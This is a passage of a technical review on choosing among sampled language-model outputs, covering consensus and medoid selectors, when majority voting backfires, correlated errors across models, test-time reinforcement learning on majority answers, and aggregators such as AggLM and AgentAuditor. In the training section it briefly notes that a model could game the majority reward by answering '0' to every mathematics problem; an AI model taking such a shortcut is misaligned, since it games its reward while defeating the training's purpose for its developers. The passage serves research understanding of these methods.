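Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry Guided Self-Consistency for Physical AI*, use the medoid of the larger group for this reason. Their method draws 4 or 16 short movement sequences at a time from a robot-control model, divides them into two groups by distance, and has the robot carry out the larger group's medoid. When the average of the pool is already close to its medoid, the method skips this division because it would split a single sound group. In simulation, the method raised success rates by 1.0 to 13.3 points over a single sample in all seven combinations of model and task set. The gains were smallest where the model already succeeded more than 90% of the time. Because the samples share most of the computation, drawing several hardly slowed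 the robot down.

**Radial consensus** uses the average only as a target. In *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*, the software embeds each final answer as a vector $u_i$ of length 1, computes the centre $c$, and returns the real answer closest to it. With equal weights this amounts to MBR, because

$$\|u_i - c\|^2 = 1 + \|c\|^2 - 2\, u_i \cdot c, \qquad u_i \cdot c = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} u_i \cdot u_j$$

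The closest answer is therefore the one with the highest average similarity to the pool. Other versions of the method give more weight to answers that are frequent, similar to the rest or probable under the model.

The method is meant for pools in which the right answer appears in several wordings. Suppose nine outputs answer the question "What is the world's deepest lake?" Two are "Lake Baikal", two "Baikal", one "Baikal in Siberia" and four "Lake Superior". A vote on exact wording returns "Lake Superior". If the embeddings of the three right wordings lie close together, the centre is nearer to them than to "Lake Superior". With equal weights, the paper's guarantee requires more than half of the outputs to have the right meaning, whereas a vote needs only a plurality.

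With Qwen2.5-3B, radial consensus with equal weights averaged 57.0% on five question sets, compared with 51.6% for the vote and 79.6% for an oracle. But a single answer, generated by always taking the most probable next token, got 53.8%, which means much of the gain over voting only made up for weaker samples. With Llama-3.2-3B, the single answer got 58.3%, beating both radial consensus (56.7%) and the vote (53.6%). Only the version of radial consensus weighted by the model's own probabilities did better, at 60.2%.

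### The similarity measure decides what is typical

Changing the measure can remove almost all of the benefit. In the tests with robot movements, Dai and colleagues normally measured the straight-line distance between two sequences of commands. When they used cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their size, one gain shrank from 13.3 points to 0.5. With cosine similarity, movements of 2 cm and 20 cm in the same direction get the same score, even though only one of them may reach the cup.

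ModeX's results also depended on how it measured similarity. With Qwen2.5-7B, it solved 78.0% of the mathematics problems using word overlap but 70.7% using sentence embeddings, which was no better than a single output. Choi and Li suspect that sentence embeddings suit ordinary prose better than the structure of code and mathematics. Changing one digit can make a solution wrong while barely altering what it is about. For summaries, the two measures gave nearly the same ROUGE scores, although word overlap can reject a good summary that uses different words.

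Two designs for a physical part can be alike in one respect and different in another, so which design is most central can depend on how similarity is measured. Haag, Kaçan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for CAD Generation via Verifier-Free Consensus Selection*, had language models write programs for computer-aided design, which a compiler turns into three-dimensional shapes. One version of their selector compares surfaces by placing points on both shapes and averaging the distance from each point to the nearest point on the other shape, a measure called Chamfer distance. It returns the shape with the lowest average distance to the rest of the pool. Another version takes a majority vote on a topological measure, the number of corners minus edges plus faces, which changes if, for instance, a part has a hole through it.

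Each version improved most on the criterion it selected by. In pools of six designs from an earlier project, selecting by surface gave the lowest Chamfer distance to the true shape, and selecting by topology gave the right topology most often.

| Selector | Chamfer distance (lower is better) | Right topology |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.0631 | 82.1% |
| The earlier project's judge | 0.0627 | 84.8% |
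| Consensus on surface | 0.0610 | 83.5% |
| Consensus on topology | 0.0611 | 84.9% |

The judge in this table is a pair of general models that describe pictures of the shapes and rank them. Consensus beat it on surface accuracy and matched it on topology.

With pools of 15 designs from four other models, consensus on surface always improved on a random choice, but the size of the improvement varied widely. The table shows how much each selector reduced the Chamfer distance. The two figures in each cell are for prompts with and without explicit measurements.

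| Generator | Consensus | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 8% and 10% | 35% and 32% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8% and 8% | 27% and 27% |
| Gemma 4 | 3% and 1% | 31% and 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% and 2% | 26% and 21% |

Consensus achieved between a quarter and a third of the possible improvement for the two weaker models, but about an eighth at most for the two stronger ones. The stronger models' pools still contained much better designs than the one consensus chose, but these weren't near the centre. In a separate test with gpt-oss-20b, consensus hardly improved beyond about nine candidates, while the oracle kept improving. Haag and colleagues note that the software rescales the shapes before comparing them, so their measure doesn't penalise a part for being the wrong size, even if the prompt states its dimensions.

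The study didn't include a reward model trained on designs, so it can't show that consensus would beat one. The evidence on robots has a similar limit. Dai and colleagues compared consensus with TACO, a selector that takes hundreds of GPU hours to train, but TACO also measures typicality. It estimates how common a movement is in the robot's training data and doesn't score quality. On five simulated tasks, consensus succeeded in 64.4% of trials and TACO in 66.0%, against 58.0% for a single sample. With 50 trials per task, the difference between the two selectors could easily be chance.

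Some systems for programming contests combine both kinds of evidence. GenCluster, the method in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), groups programs by behaviour and then has a language model compare the groups in a tournament. With 5,000 programs per subtask from gpt-oss-120b, it reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. On the easier LiveCodeBench problems, the vote by behaviour that Launer and colleagues tested did at least about as well as GenCluster without using a language model as a judge.

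### Open-ended prompts with little to choose between

All these selectors need some variety in the pool. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) tested what happens without it. They gave three small models trained to follow instructions 120 open-ended prompts, such as requests for advice, ideas or stories. Their selector embedded up to 64 answers per prompt, clustered them by meaning, and returned the medoid of the largest cluster. GPT-4o-mini then scored the chosen answers from 1 to 10.

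On open-ended prompts, the best gain over a single answer was 0.30 points, while on 200 mathematics problems the same method raised one model's accuracy from 59% to 67.5%. The open-ended gain was small because the answers were too alike. For the median prompt, 97% of that model's answers fell into one cluster. All 64 of its answers to "Should I buy a horse?" opened the same way and differed only in the factors they listed.

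When Ahmed and Elafifi dropped the clustering and chose the typical answer by taking the medoid of the whole pool, the average score changed by 0.03 points, well within the noise. Having the model read its own answers and pick the most consistent one raised the score by about 0.3 points with 8 samples and by no measurable amount with 64.

The uniformity seems to come from the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. In the same model before that training, the largest cluster held only 38% of the answers to the median prompt. But those answers were much worse, and voting over them still gave worse results than a single answer from the trained model. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 also lowered the score of a single answer, by 0.81 points, and voting recovered only 0.17 of that.

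Ahmed and Elafifi conclude that the limit is in the samples, not the selector. Their evidence supports this for selectors based on typicality, but they didn't test a reward model or an oracle. They also note that the embeddings can group together answers that share a layout but differ in substance. Two answers about the horse could have the same opening and headings while only one includes the yearly cost of a stable. A scorer that measures quality might distinguish them.

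## Questions on which most samples share the same error

When nearly all the samples in a pool agree, a selector has few alternatives, and the shared answer may be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often majority voting does harm on 198 hard four-option questions from GPQA. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question at least 64 times at temperature 0.7. Bahuguna developed predictions using 47 of the questions and published them before analysing the other 151, where they all held.

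Voting "backfires" on a question if a vote over 64 samples is less likely to be right than a single sample:

$$\text{accuracy}(64) - \text{accuracy}(1) < 0$$

This happened on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average, because the losses are usually small and the gains large. If 10% of the samples are right and another answer is more common, voting lowers the chance of a correct answer from 10% to about zero. If 40% are right and no other answer is as common, voting raises that chance from 40% to nearly 100%. Qwen's largest loss on a single question was 47 percentage points, and its largest gain was 66.

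The backfire rate overstates the harm from voting because it counts a fall in accuracy from 3% to zero the same as a fall from 47% to zero. It also includes nearly every question that the vote gets wrong, since single-sample accuracy is usually above zero. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63% of the questions, so its backfire rate of 57% mostly reflects how hard the test was for this model. The test was also hard for Llama, whose single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Still, people often treat voting as a safe way to gain accuracy, and Qwen scored 31.8% on the 151 held-out questions with or without the vote, which took 64 times the computation.

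### Why more votes make the error certain

For a given question, the samples are independent because each uses fresh random draws. A vote over many samples therefore returns the model's most probable answer, and if that answer is wrong, adding samples makes the error almost certain.

The classical argument for majority decisions is the Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785. It assumes that voters choose between two options and that each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 if $p$ is above one half and 0 if $p$ is below it. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time at $p = 0.6$ and about 2% of the time at $p = 0.4$. When there are more than two answers, the right one has to be the most probable, but its probability can be below one half.

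For a language model, this condition has to hold on each question separately. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on two thirds of a set of yes-or-no questions and 30% of the time on the rest. A majority vote over many samples gets the easier two thirds right and the others wrong, so it scores 67%, while a single sample averages 70%. Applying the theorem to that 70% average would wrongly predict a near-perfect score for the vote. Kim (2026) notes in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* that guarantees like Condorcet's need suitably independent errors, and that independent outputs alone aren't enough. Across the whole set, errors by the same model are far from independent, because a hard question makes every sample on it more likely to be wrong.

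Suppose the right answer to a question has probability 30%, one wrong answer has 45%, and the remaining 25% is spread over wrong answers that never repeat.

| Samples | Chance that the vote is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 25 | 19% |
| 64 | 8% |
| 101 | 4% |
| 400 | 0.02% |

With 25 samples, the right answer is missing from only about one pool in 7,500. An oracle that recognizes the right answer would therefore nearly always succeed, but finding it without an oracle takes evidence other than the vote count.

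Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the agreement on wrong answers this simple account explains. They took batches of 32 or 50 samples in which the most common answer was wrong and measured the share of samples that gave it. For comparison, they estimated each question's answer probabilities from its other batches, simulated independent votes with those probabilities, and measured the same share in the simulated batches where a wrong answer won.

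For five open-weight models, the simulated agreement was 100% to 106% of the real agreement on both GPQA and AIME problems. Estimating the probabilities from only a few batches explains the small excess. For three GPT-4.1 models, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA but only 59% to 78% on AIME. The GPT-4.1 samples came from many people who each wrote their own prompts, so the answer probabilities could differ between batches for the same question. When Zhang and colleagues allowed for these differences, the simulation overestimated the agreement on AIME. The simple account therefore works well where every sample used the same prompt, but it doesn't explain why a particular wrong answer is so probable.

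### Agreement as a warning sign

Trusting the vote only when most of the samples agree works poorly as a safeguard in Bahuguna's data. The table shows how often the most common answer was right.

| Share of samples giving the most common answer | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

For Llama, high agreement did not indicate correctness. Bahuguna also tried a rule that accepts the most common of eight answers if at least 75% agree and otherwise votes over 64. It matched the accuracy of always voting over 64 while using 63% of the samples for Qwen and 71% for Llama.

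The probability the model gave the answer letter was no more useful for choosing between samples on the same question. When a sample disagreed with the majority, the odds of its letter over the next most likely one were typically at least 780 million to one. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning before the letter has usually settled the answer. Samples vary because their reasoning differs, and the model then gives the resulting letter a probability close to 1.

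*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found a similar problem in a larger and more capable model. The study analysed 265,000 samples from three versions of GPT-4.1, in batches of 50. On GPQA, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1 model's samples agreed in 77% of the batches, and the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those batches. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often and was about as accurate. When its prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the error rate at high agreement fell to 28%. Higher agreement was correlated with higher accuracy for every model and question set, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

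Agreement worked better in a test of agents, which answer questions by searching documents over several steps. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 200 questions. Voting over three runs raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87% to 88% for three of the models, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. For Gemini, it raised accuracy by barely one percentage point.

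Mehta attributes the weak vote to errors made early in a run, such as a wrong search that misdirects all the later steps. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the runs took nearly the same steps and the majority answer was wrong. A few of these failures were scoring mistakes, in which the agent named the right person but spelled the name differently from the answer key.

### Letting different models vote

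When one model's samples share a misconception, separately trained models might not share it. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu tested this on fixed pools of 12 solutions from Qwen3-235B. Three other models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each solved the problem once without seeing the pool. The selector then returned the solution whose answer matched the most of these models' answers, breaking ties by how often the answer appeared in the pool.

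Four trained scorers chose solutions from the same pools. Two score each step, AceMath scores the whole solution, and ThinkPRM writes out a check before judging the solution. Qwen3-235B also rated its own solutions from 0 to 10. The figures are percentages of problems answered correctly.

| Selector | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote within the pool | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
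| Qwen3-235B rating its own solutions | 93.2 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math step-level, 7B | 92.8 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math step-level, 72B | 94.6 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
| AceMath outcome, 72B | 95.6 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| ThinkPRM, 14B | 93.6 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 26.8 |
| Other models' answers | 96.6 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| Oracle | 98.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |

The other models' answers were the best guide on three of the four sets and tied with AceMath on AIME 2024. They also beat the vote within the pool on olympiad mathematics, by 72.6% to 65.4%. Some of the leads are too small to mean much. The 2.6-point lead over the vote within the pool on GPQA and the one-point lead over AceMath on MATH-500 could be chance, and the lead over AceMath on AIME 2025 is a single problem.

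The low scores are strange, because Qwen3-235B's vote got 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, while a vote over samples from the much smaller Qwen3-32B solved 26 of the 30 problems (87%) in the study of tool-using judges. One possible cause is Liu's prompt, which required every model to number its steps, end each one with a named quantity and its value, and finish in a fixed format. That may have replaced the long free reasoning these models normally do, or answers may not have matched the format.

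Grading probably affected the GPQA scores too. According to the paper, the grader compared option letters, but the example answers in its appendix are words and numbers, such as an energy in kilojoules per gram. If the models had to write an answer without seeing the options, the scores aren't comparable with ordinary GPQA results, and strict matching would reject some correct answers. The MMLU-Pro results are similarly odd, because only 48.9% of the questions had a right answer among the 12 samples, which is very low for a strong model on multiple-choice questions.

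All the selectors chose from the same pools and were graded the same way, so the ranking still has some value. But it may not hold for models that reason at full length.

### Independent errors or better models

Besides helping to choose between solutions, the other models' answers can add knowledge that the generator may lack. When the four models, including Qwen, answered the 2024 AIME problems directly and voted, they got 70.0%. The oracle for Qwen's pool got only 56.7%, so the group solved some problems for which all 12 of Qwen's solutions were wrong. Removing either Claude or Kimi lowered the group's accuracy to 50%, while removing either Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77%. Much of the gain on this exam therefore seems to come from adding two stronger models.

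Liu ran a fairer test of whether independent errors improve voting by comparing groups with the same average accuracy. In the single-model groups, each of the four models voted with two to four of its own samples, and Liu averaged the four results. In the mixed groups, two to four different models contributed one sample each. The mixed groups were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate on the 2024 AIME, but the difference ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points on the 2025 AIME and GPQA. Errors were less correlated between models from different developers (0.47 on average) than between samples from one model (0.68). But mixing models brought a clear gain on only one 30-problem exam, so independent errors probably explain only part of the improvement in the main table.

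Kim's results also suggest modest expectations. Kim formed every possible group of three from 20 to 30 models and counted a vote as right if at least two of the three were right. If $D$ is the average share of questions that both members of a pair get wrong, and $F$ is the share that all three get wrong, then

$$\text{vote accuracy} = 1 - 3D + 2F$$

Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time and we take their majority vote. Let $D$ be the probability that a given pair are both wrong, and $F$ the probability that all three are wrong. If their errors are independent, $D = 0.04$ and $F = 0.008$, so the vote is right 89.6% of the time. If the models often fail together, with $D = 0.12$ and $F = 0.09$, the vote is right only 82% of the time.

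The vote beat the group's best member in 9.95% of groups on MMLU-Pro, 4.68% on a test of common misconceptions, and 0.61% on questions that require combining facts from several documents. In every group, some member correctly answered a question that the best member got wrong. Beating the best member is a strict standard, though, because a user may not know in advance which model is best.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found high agreement between models when both were wrong, especially between accurate ones, so replacing weak models with strong ones may make the errors more alike. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5%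 for the best single model and 98.4% for an oracle.

### When every model gives the same wrong answer

A vote can't reveal an error that all the models share, because the result looks the same as agreement on the truth. *LLMs as a Jury* gives a formula for how often this happens with $M$ models:

$$P(\text{all agree on one wrong answer}) = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

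Here $a$ is the models' average accuracy, $\rho$ is the correlation between two models' errors, and $s$ is the chance that a wrong model gives the most popular wrong answer. The product is the probability that all the models are wrong. Each factor is the chance that the next model is wrong, given that all the previous ones were.

If four models have an average accuracy of 60% and an error correlation of 0.5, then $k = 1$ and the first model is wrong with probability 0.4. When the first is wrong, the second is also wrong with probability $(0.4 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.7$. When the first two are wrong, the third is wrong with probability 0.8, and when the first three are wrong, the fourth is wrong with probability 0.85. Multiplying these probabilities shows that all four models are wrong on 19% of the questions, compared with $0.4^4$, or 2.6%, if their errors were independent.

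How often the models agree on a wrong answer then depends mainly on $s$. If half of all wrong answers are the popular one, all four models agree on it $0.5^4 \times 0.19$, or about 1.2%, of the time. If 90% are, they agree on it 12.5% of the time. With eight models, these figures fall to about 0.05% and 5.5%. Adding models helps much less when one misconception accounts for nearly all the errors.

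In Liu's tests, all four models agreed on a wrong answer for 14.3% of the MMLU-Pro questions, 3.0% of the GPQA questions and almost none of the competition mathematics questions. When the formula allowed for only one popular wrong answer, it predicted 41% for MMLU-Pro. Replacing $s^M$ with a sum of such terms, to allow for several, lowered the prediction to 15.5%. The formula's inputs come from questions with known answers, so it can't estimate the risk in a new field without some labelled examples.

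Liu read all six GPQA questions on which all four models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. On two of them, the models were right and the grader had rejected their wording. On a third, the models gave an energy as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram. The shared error was clearer on a physics question about a particle accelerator, where all four models made the same assumption and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

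These figures cover only unanimous errors, but a wrong answer can also win a split vote. Unanimous answers were much more reliable on MATH-500 than on GPQA. The four models agreed on 85% of the MATH-500 problems and were right on 99.5% of those. On GPQA, they agreed on only 13% of the questions and were right on 77% of those.

### The majority answer as a training reward

Some researchers train a model on its own majority answers, a method called test-time reinforcement learning. The model generates a group of samples for each question without a known answer. The software treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the samples that gave it, updating the model to make such samples more probable. If the majority is wrong, the update makes the error more common and more likely to win the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and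 reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied the process on multiple-choice questions. In its simplest form, one group of $G$ samples changes the logit of answer $a$ in proportion to

$$\frac{N_a}{G}\left(\mathbf{1}[a = L] - f\right)$$

where $N_a$ is the number of samples that gave the answer, $L$ is the most common answer, and $f$ is that answer's share of the group. Suppose four of eight samples give one wrong answer, three give the right answer and one gives something else. The popular wrong answer's change is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and the right answer's is $0.375 \times (-0.5) = -0.19$. The training has made the right answer less likely, although it was only one vote behind.

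Each question eventually ends up with a single answer. If two answers start close together, luck in the first few groups can decide which one wins. In one simulated example, the answer that started second won 30% of the time. Once an answer is well ahead, each update tends to widen its lead. Hwang and colleagues counted a question as decided when one answer reached a probability of 95%. They continued training on some sets of questions for 300 steps, and none of the 1,792 decided questions in those sets later switched to another answer.

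Training on majority answers often works well even when some of those answers are wrong. *CoRE* (2026) reports that it raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points over the untrained model, across 42 combinations of model and question set. Part of the reason is that training on a wrong label still penalises every other wrong answer.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, 2026) offers a more general explanation, based on measuring how individual responses update five models. Wrong majority answers on different questions push the model in unrelated directions, so their effects largely cancel over a large batch. The remaining update points in nearly the same direction as one based on the true answers. Wilson found that flipping up to 30% of the true labels at random hardly changed this direction, but flipping the same share by a rule that applied to every question destroyed it.

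Rewards from a reward model also performed worse in this comparison, because the model can give higher rewards to the same kind of response on every question. Its errors then add up over a batch instead of cancelling out, as errors specific to single questions do. However, training on true answers led to higher majority-vote accuracy on new questions than training on majority answers.

In the worst case, the model learns a shortcut that is rewarded on every question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could earn the full majority reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem.

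Using other models' majority answer as the label can help a weak model avoid reinforcing its own errors. Liu generated solutions with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, kept those that matched a chosen label, and trained the model on them. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 1.5 points with the model's own majority answer as the label, 4.5 with the majority answer of three other models, and 5.5 with the true answer. A 7-billion-parameter model did not benefit from using the other models' label, gaining 9.0 points with its own majority answer, 8.5 with the other models' and 10.5 with the true answer. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

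## Problems whose right answer is rare among the samples

In 2024, Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write 10,000 solutions to each of 128 problems from the MATH set. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer in the pool, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. The researchers selected answers from the same pools by majority vote, by best-of-N with the reward model ArmoRM, and by a vote weighted by ArmoRM's scores. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the largest improvement in the accuracy of the chosen answers with any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

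The extra coverage comes from problems that the model almost never gets right. A single sample was right about 27% of the time on average. If every problem had that success rate, 100 samples would miss practically none of them, but they missed 17%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, explain the slow rise by letting the success rate differ from problem to problem. If the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, then for large $n$ the share of problems with no right answer among $n$ samples is about

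$$\text{share missed} \approx \frac{c}{n^{a}}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $a$ is smaller when more problems have success rates close to zero. In Brown and colleagues' data, the missed share fell from 17.1% to 1.56% as $n$ grew a hundredfold, which gives an $a$ of about 0.52. At that rate, halving the missed share takes nearly four times as many samples. The problems gained late have only a few right answers among thousands of wrong ones, far too few to win a vote.

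Coverage probably overstates what even a good selector could find, because it counts lucky guesses. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, was right on 0.27% of single attempts at MATH problems, yet its coverage reached 57% with 10,000 attempts. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so some of those successes must be guesses, and a selector that evaluates the reasoning would have no basis for choosing them. On the easier GSM8K problems, however, Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct solutions and found sound reasoning in more than 90%. Of the 15 they read from problems with a success rate below 10%, 11 were sound, one was not, and three belonged to a problem with a wrong answer key.

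Coverage was still much higher than selection accuracy in 2026. With 256 samples per problem from the small model Llama-3.2-1B, Bay and Yearick found coverage of 88% on MATH-500, but the vote levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. The right answer had more than half of the samples on only 20% of the problems, so the vote reached 45% only because the errors were scattered on many of the others. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) compares six models on four sets of mathematics problems. On average, 32 samples included a right answer 14.4 percentage points more often than a single sample was right. The difference was smallest for strong models that already solved nearly every problem.

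*ScaleDiag* (2026) reports the same problem in a different task, giving the coordinates of an item on a computer screen. For four models, a pool of eight attempts contained a correct position 5.1 to 11.0 points more often than the model's single most probable attempt was correct. Choosing the medoid, the most central position in the pool, changed accuracy by only −1.4 to +0.3 points. When the single attempt failed but the pool contained a correct position, often only one or two of the eight attempts were correct.

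### How many wrong votes a selector could correct

A majority vote can be wrong because the right answer was outvoted or because no sample reached it. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) measured how often each happens on 150 problems from five recent mathematics contests. They sampled 16 solutions per problem from each of three open reasoning models: R1-8B (a small model from DeepSeek), gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B.

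Across the three models, the vote picked a right answer in 78.4% of cases, and the pool contained one in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the pool contained a right answer only 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). A perfect selector would therefore gain about nine percentage points. The remaining 12% of cases had no right answer in the pool, so fixing them would require generating new answers.

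### Rescues and regressions

A method that overrules the vote can do harm as well as good. Ma and Zhang call a change from a wrong answer to a right one a **rescue** and a change from a right answer to a wrong one a **regression**. Replacing one wrong answer with another has no effect on accuracy. With $R$ rescues and $D$ regressions in $N$ cases, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta A = \frac{R - D}{N}$$

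This makes a good vote hard to improve. With 78 right votes and nine recoverable ones per 100 cases, a method that corrects half of the nine gains 4.5 points, but loses that entire gain if it also makes 6% of the right votes wrong.

New answers came from three sources: the same model solving the problem eight more times, the same model writing eight programs that compute the answer, or a different model solving the problem eight times. A new answer replaced the one chosen by vote only if at least $k$ of the eight attempts agreed on it. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. Each result for a second model is an average over three pairs.

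| Source of the eight new answers | $k = 5$ | $k = 6$ | $k = 7$ | $k = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, solving again | +0.74 | +0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, writing programs | +2.15 | +2.59 | +2.52 | +1.70 |
| More accurate second model | +8.59 | +5.03 | +3.19 | +0.30 |
| Less accurate second model | −1.19 | −0.67 | +0.22 | +0.52 |

Solving the problem again hardly ever changed the answer. When the vote was wrong, no answer got five votes from the eight new attempts in 60% of cases, and the new attempts confirmed the wrong answer in 31%. This is expected, since the new attempts come from the same distribution as the old ones.

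Programs did better, producing 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases at $k = 5$, and 2.59 rescues and no regressions at $k = 6$. Running the code seems to matter. In a separate test, gpt-oss-20b's programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points when a computer ran them, but when the model predicted what the same programs would print, it never overruled the vote. However, that gain came from only five distinct questions. A program can also run without errors but solve the wrong problem, and many attempts produced no usable output.

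Adding a more accurate second model gave the largest gains, but they disappear when the combination is compared with that model alone. At $k = 5$, adding eight answers from Qwen3-30B raised R1-8B's accuracy from 69.6% to 83.6%. A plain vote over those eight answers got 84.0%, so the 16 samples from R1-8B added nothing. The best combination, gpt-oss-20b corrected by Qwen3-30B, scored 1.8 points above a vote over 16 Qwen3-30B samples. The confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.7 to 4.4 points, so the experiment doesn't show that combining models beats using the stronger one alone.

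Asking a stronger model to choose among the existing answers was also unreliable. When gpt-oss-120b picked from R1-8B's five most common answers, accuracy rose by 4.9 points on one set of questions and fell by 1.1 on another.

### Methods for recovering outvoted answers

**AggLM** is a model that reads a pool of solutions and writes a final one. Zhao and colleagues trained it from Qwen3-1.7B on sets of eight solutions to problems with known answers, and rewarded it whenever its final answer was right. They told it that any, all or none of the solutions may be correct, and instructed it to correct mistakes and combine useful ideas. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament.

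| Generator | Contest | Majority vote | AggLM | Right answer in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | 67.9 | 70.7 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2025 | 45.9 | 50.0 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HMMT 2024 | 29.0 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HMMT 2025 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 81.6 | 82.4 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 78.7 | 79.7 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | HMMT 2024 | 44.6 | 53.0 | 61.7 |
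| Qwen3-8B | HMMT 2025 | 56.4 | 60.7 | 65.5 |

AggLM closed between about a fifth and just over half of the gap between the vote and coverage. Coverage isn't a strict limit, because AggLM can write an answer that no solution in the pool gave. On one geometry problem where every input solution was wrong, it worked out the right answer, 510. It then nearly switched to 508, which one of the solutions had given, but kept 510.

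Zhao and colleagues sorted AggLM's results by the size of the largest group of matching answers. AggLM's gain over the majority vote was greatest when that group was small, and it did about as well as the vote when the group was large. They give no separate figures for how much AggLM gains when the majority is wrong and how much it loses when the majority is right.

AggLM did better when its training balanced sets of samples in which the majority was wrong with sets in which it was right. Trained only on wrong-majority sets, it reached 46.1% on the 2025 AIME, barely above the majority vote. Trained on every available set, most of which had a right majority, it reached 46.7%. It reached the 50.0% shown in the table when trained on all the wrong-majority sets and half as many right-majority ones.

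**AgentAuditor** looks for the place where solutions part ways. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, designed it for systems in which several copies of a model work on a problem and may debate or criticise each other's work. It proceeds in four steps:

1. Split each solution into short reasoning steps.
2. Merge the solutions into a tree. Steps with similar meanings share a node, and a step that matches none of the existing ones starts a new branch.
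3. At each fork, give a judging model the steps that led there and the next few steps of each branch, and have it choose the better-supported branch.
4. Follow the chosen branches to a final answer. The method can also keep several branches alive in case an early choice was wrong.

In one example about sharing pizzas, one branch mixed up quantities for pizzas of different sizes and another added Kate to the headcount. Such errors are easier to detect when the judge sees only the steps in dispute. The judge also should not favor a branch just because more solutions follow it, so the team trained it on forks where one branch led to the right answer and the other to a wrong one, with varying numbers of solutions on each side.

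The table separates questions where the majority answer was right from those where it outvoted a right answer. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, right answer outvoted | AMC, majority right | AMC, right answer outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Model judging whole solutions | 89.6 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 72.7 |
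| Model solving the problem afresh | 76.9 | 34.7 | 75.0 | 3.6 |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3 | 65.4 | 91.7 | 81.8 |

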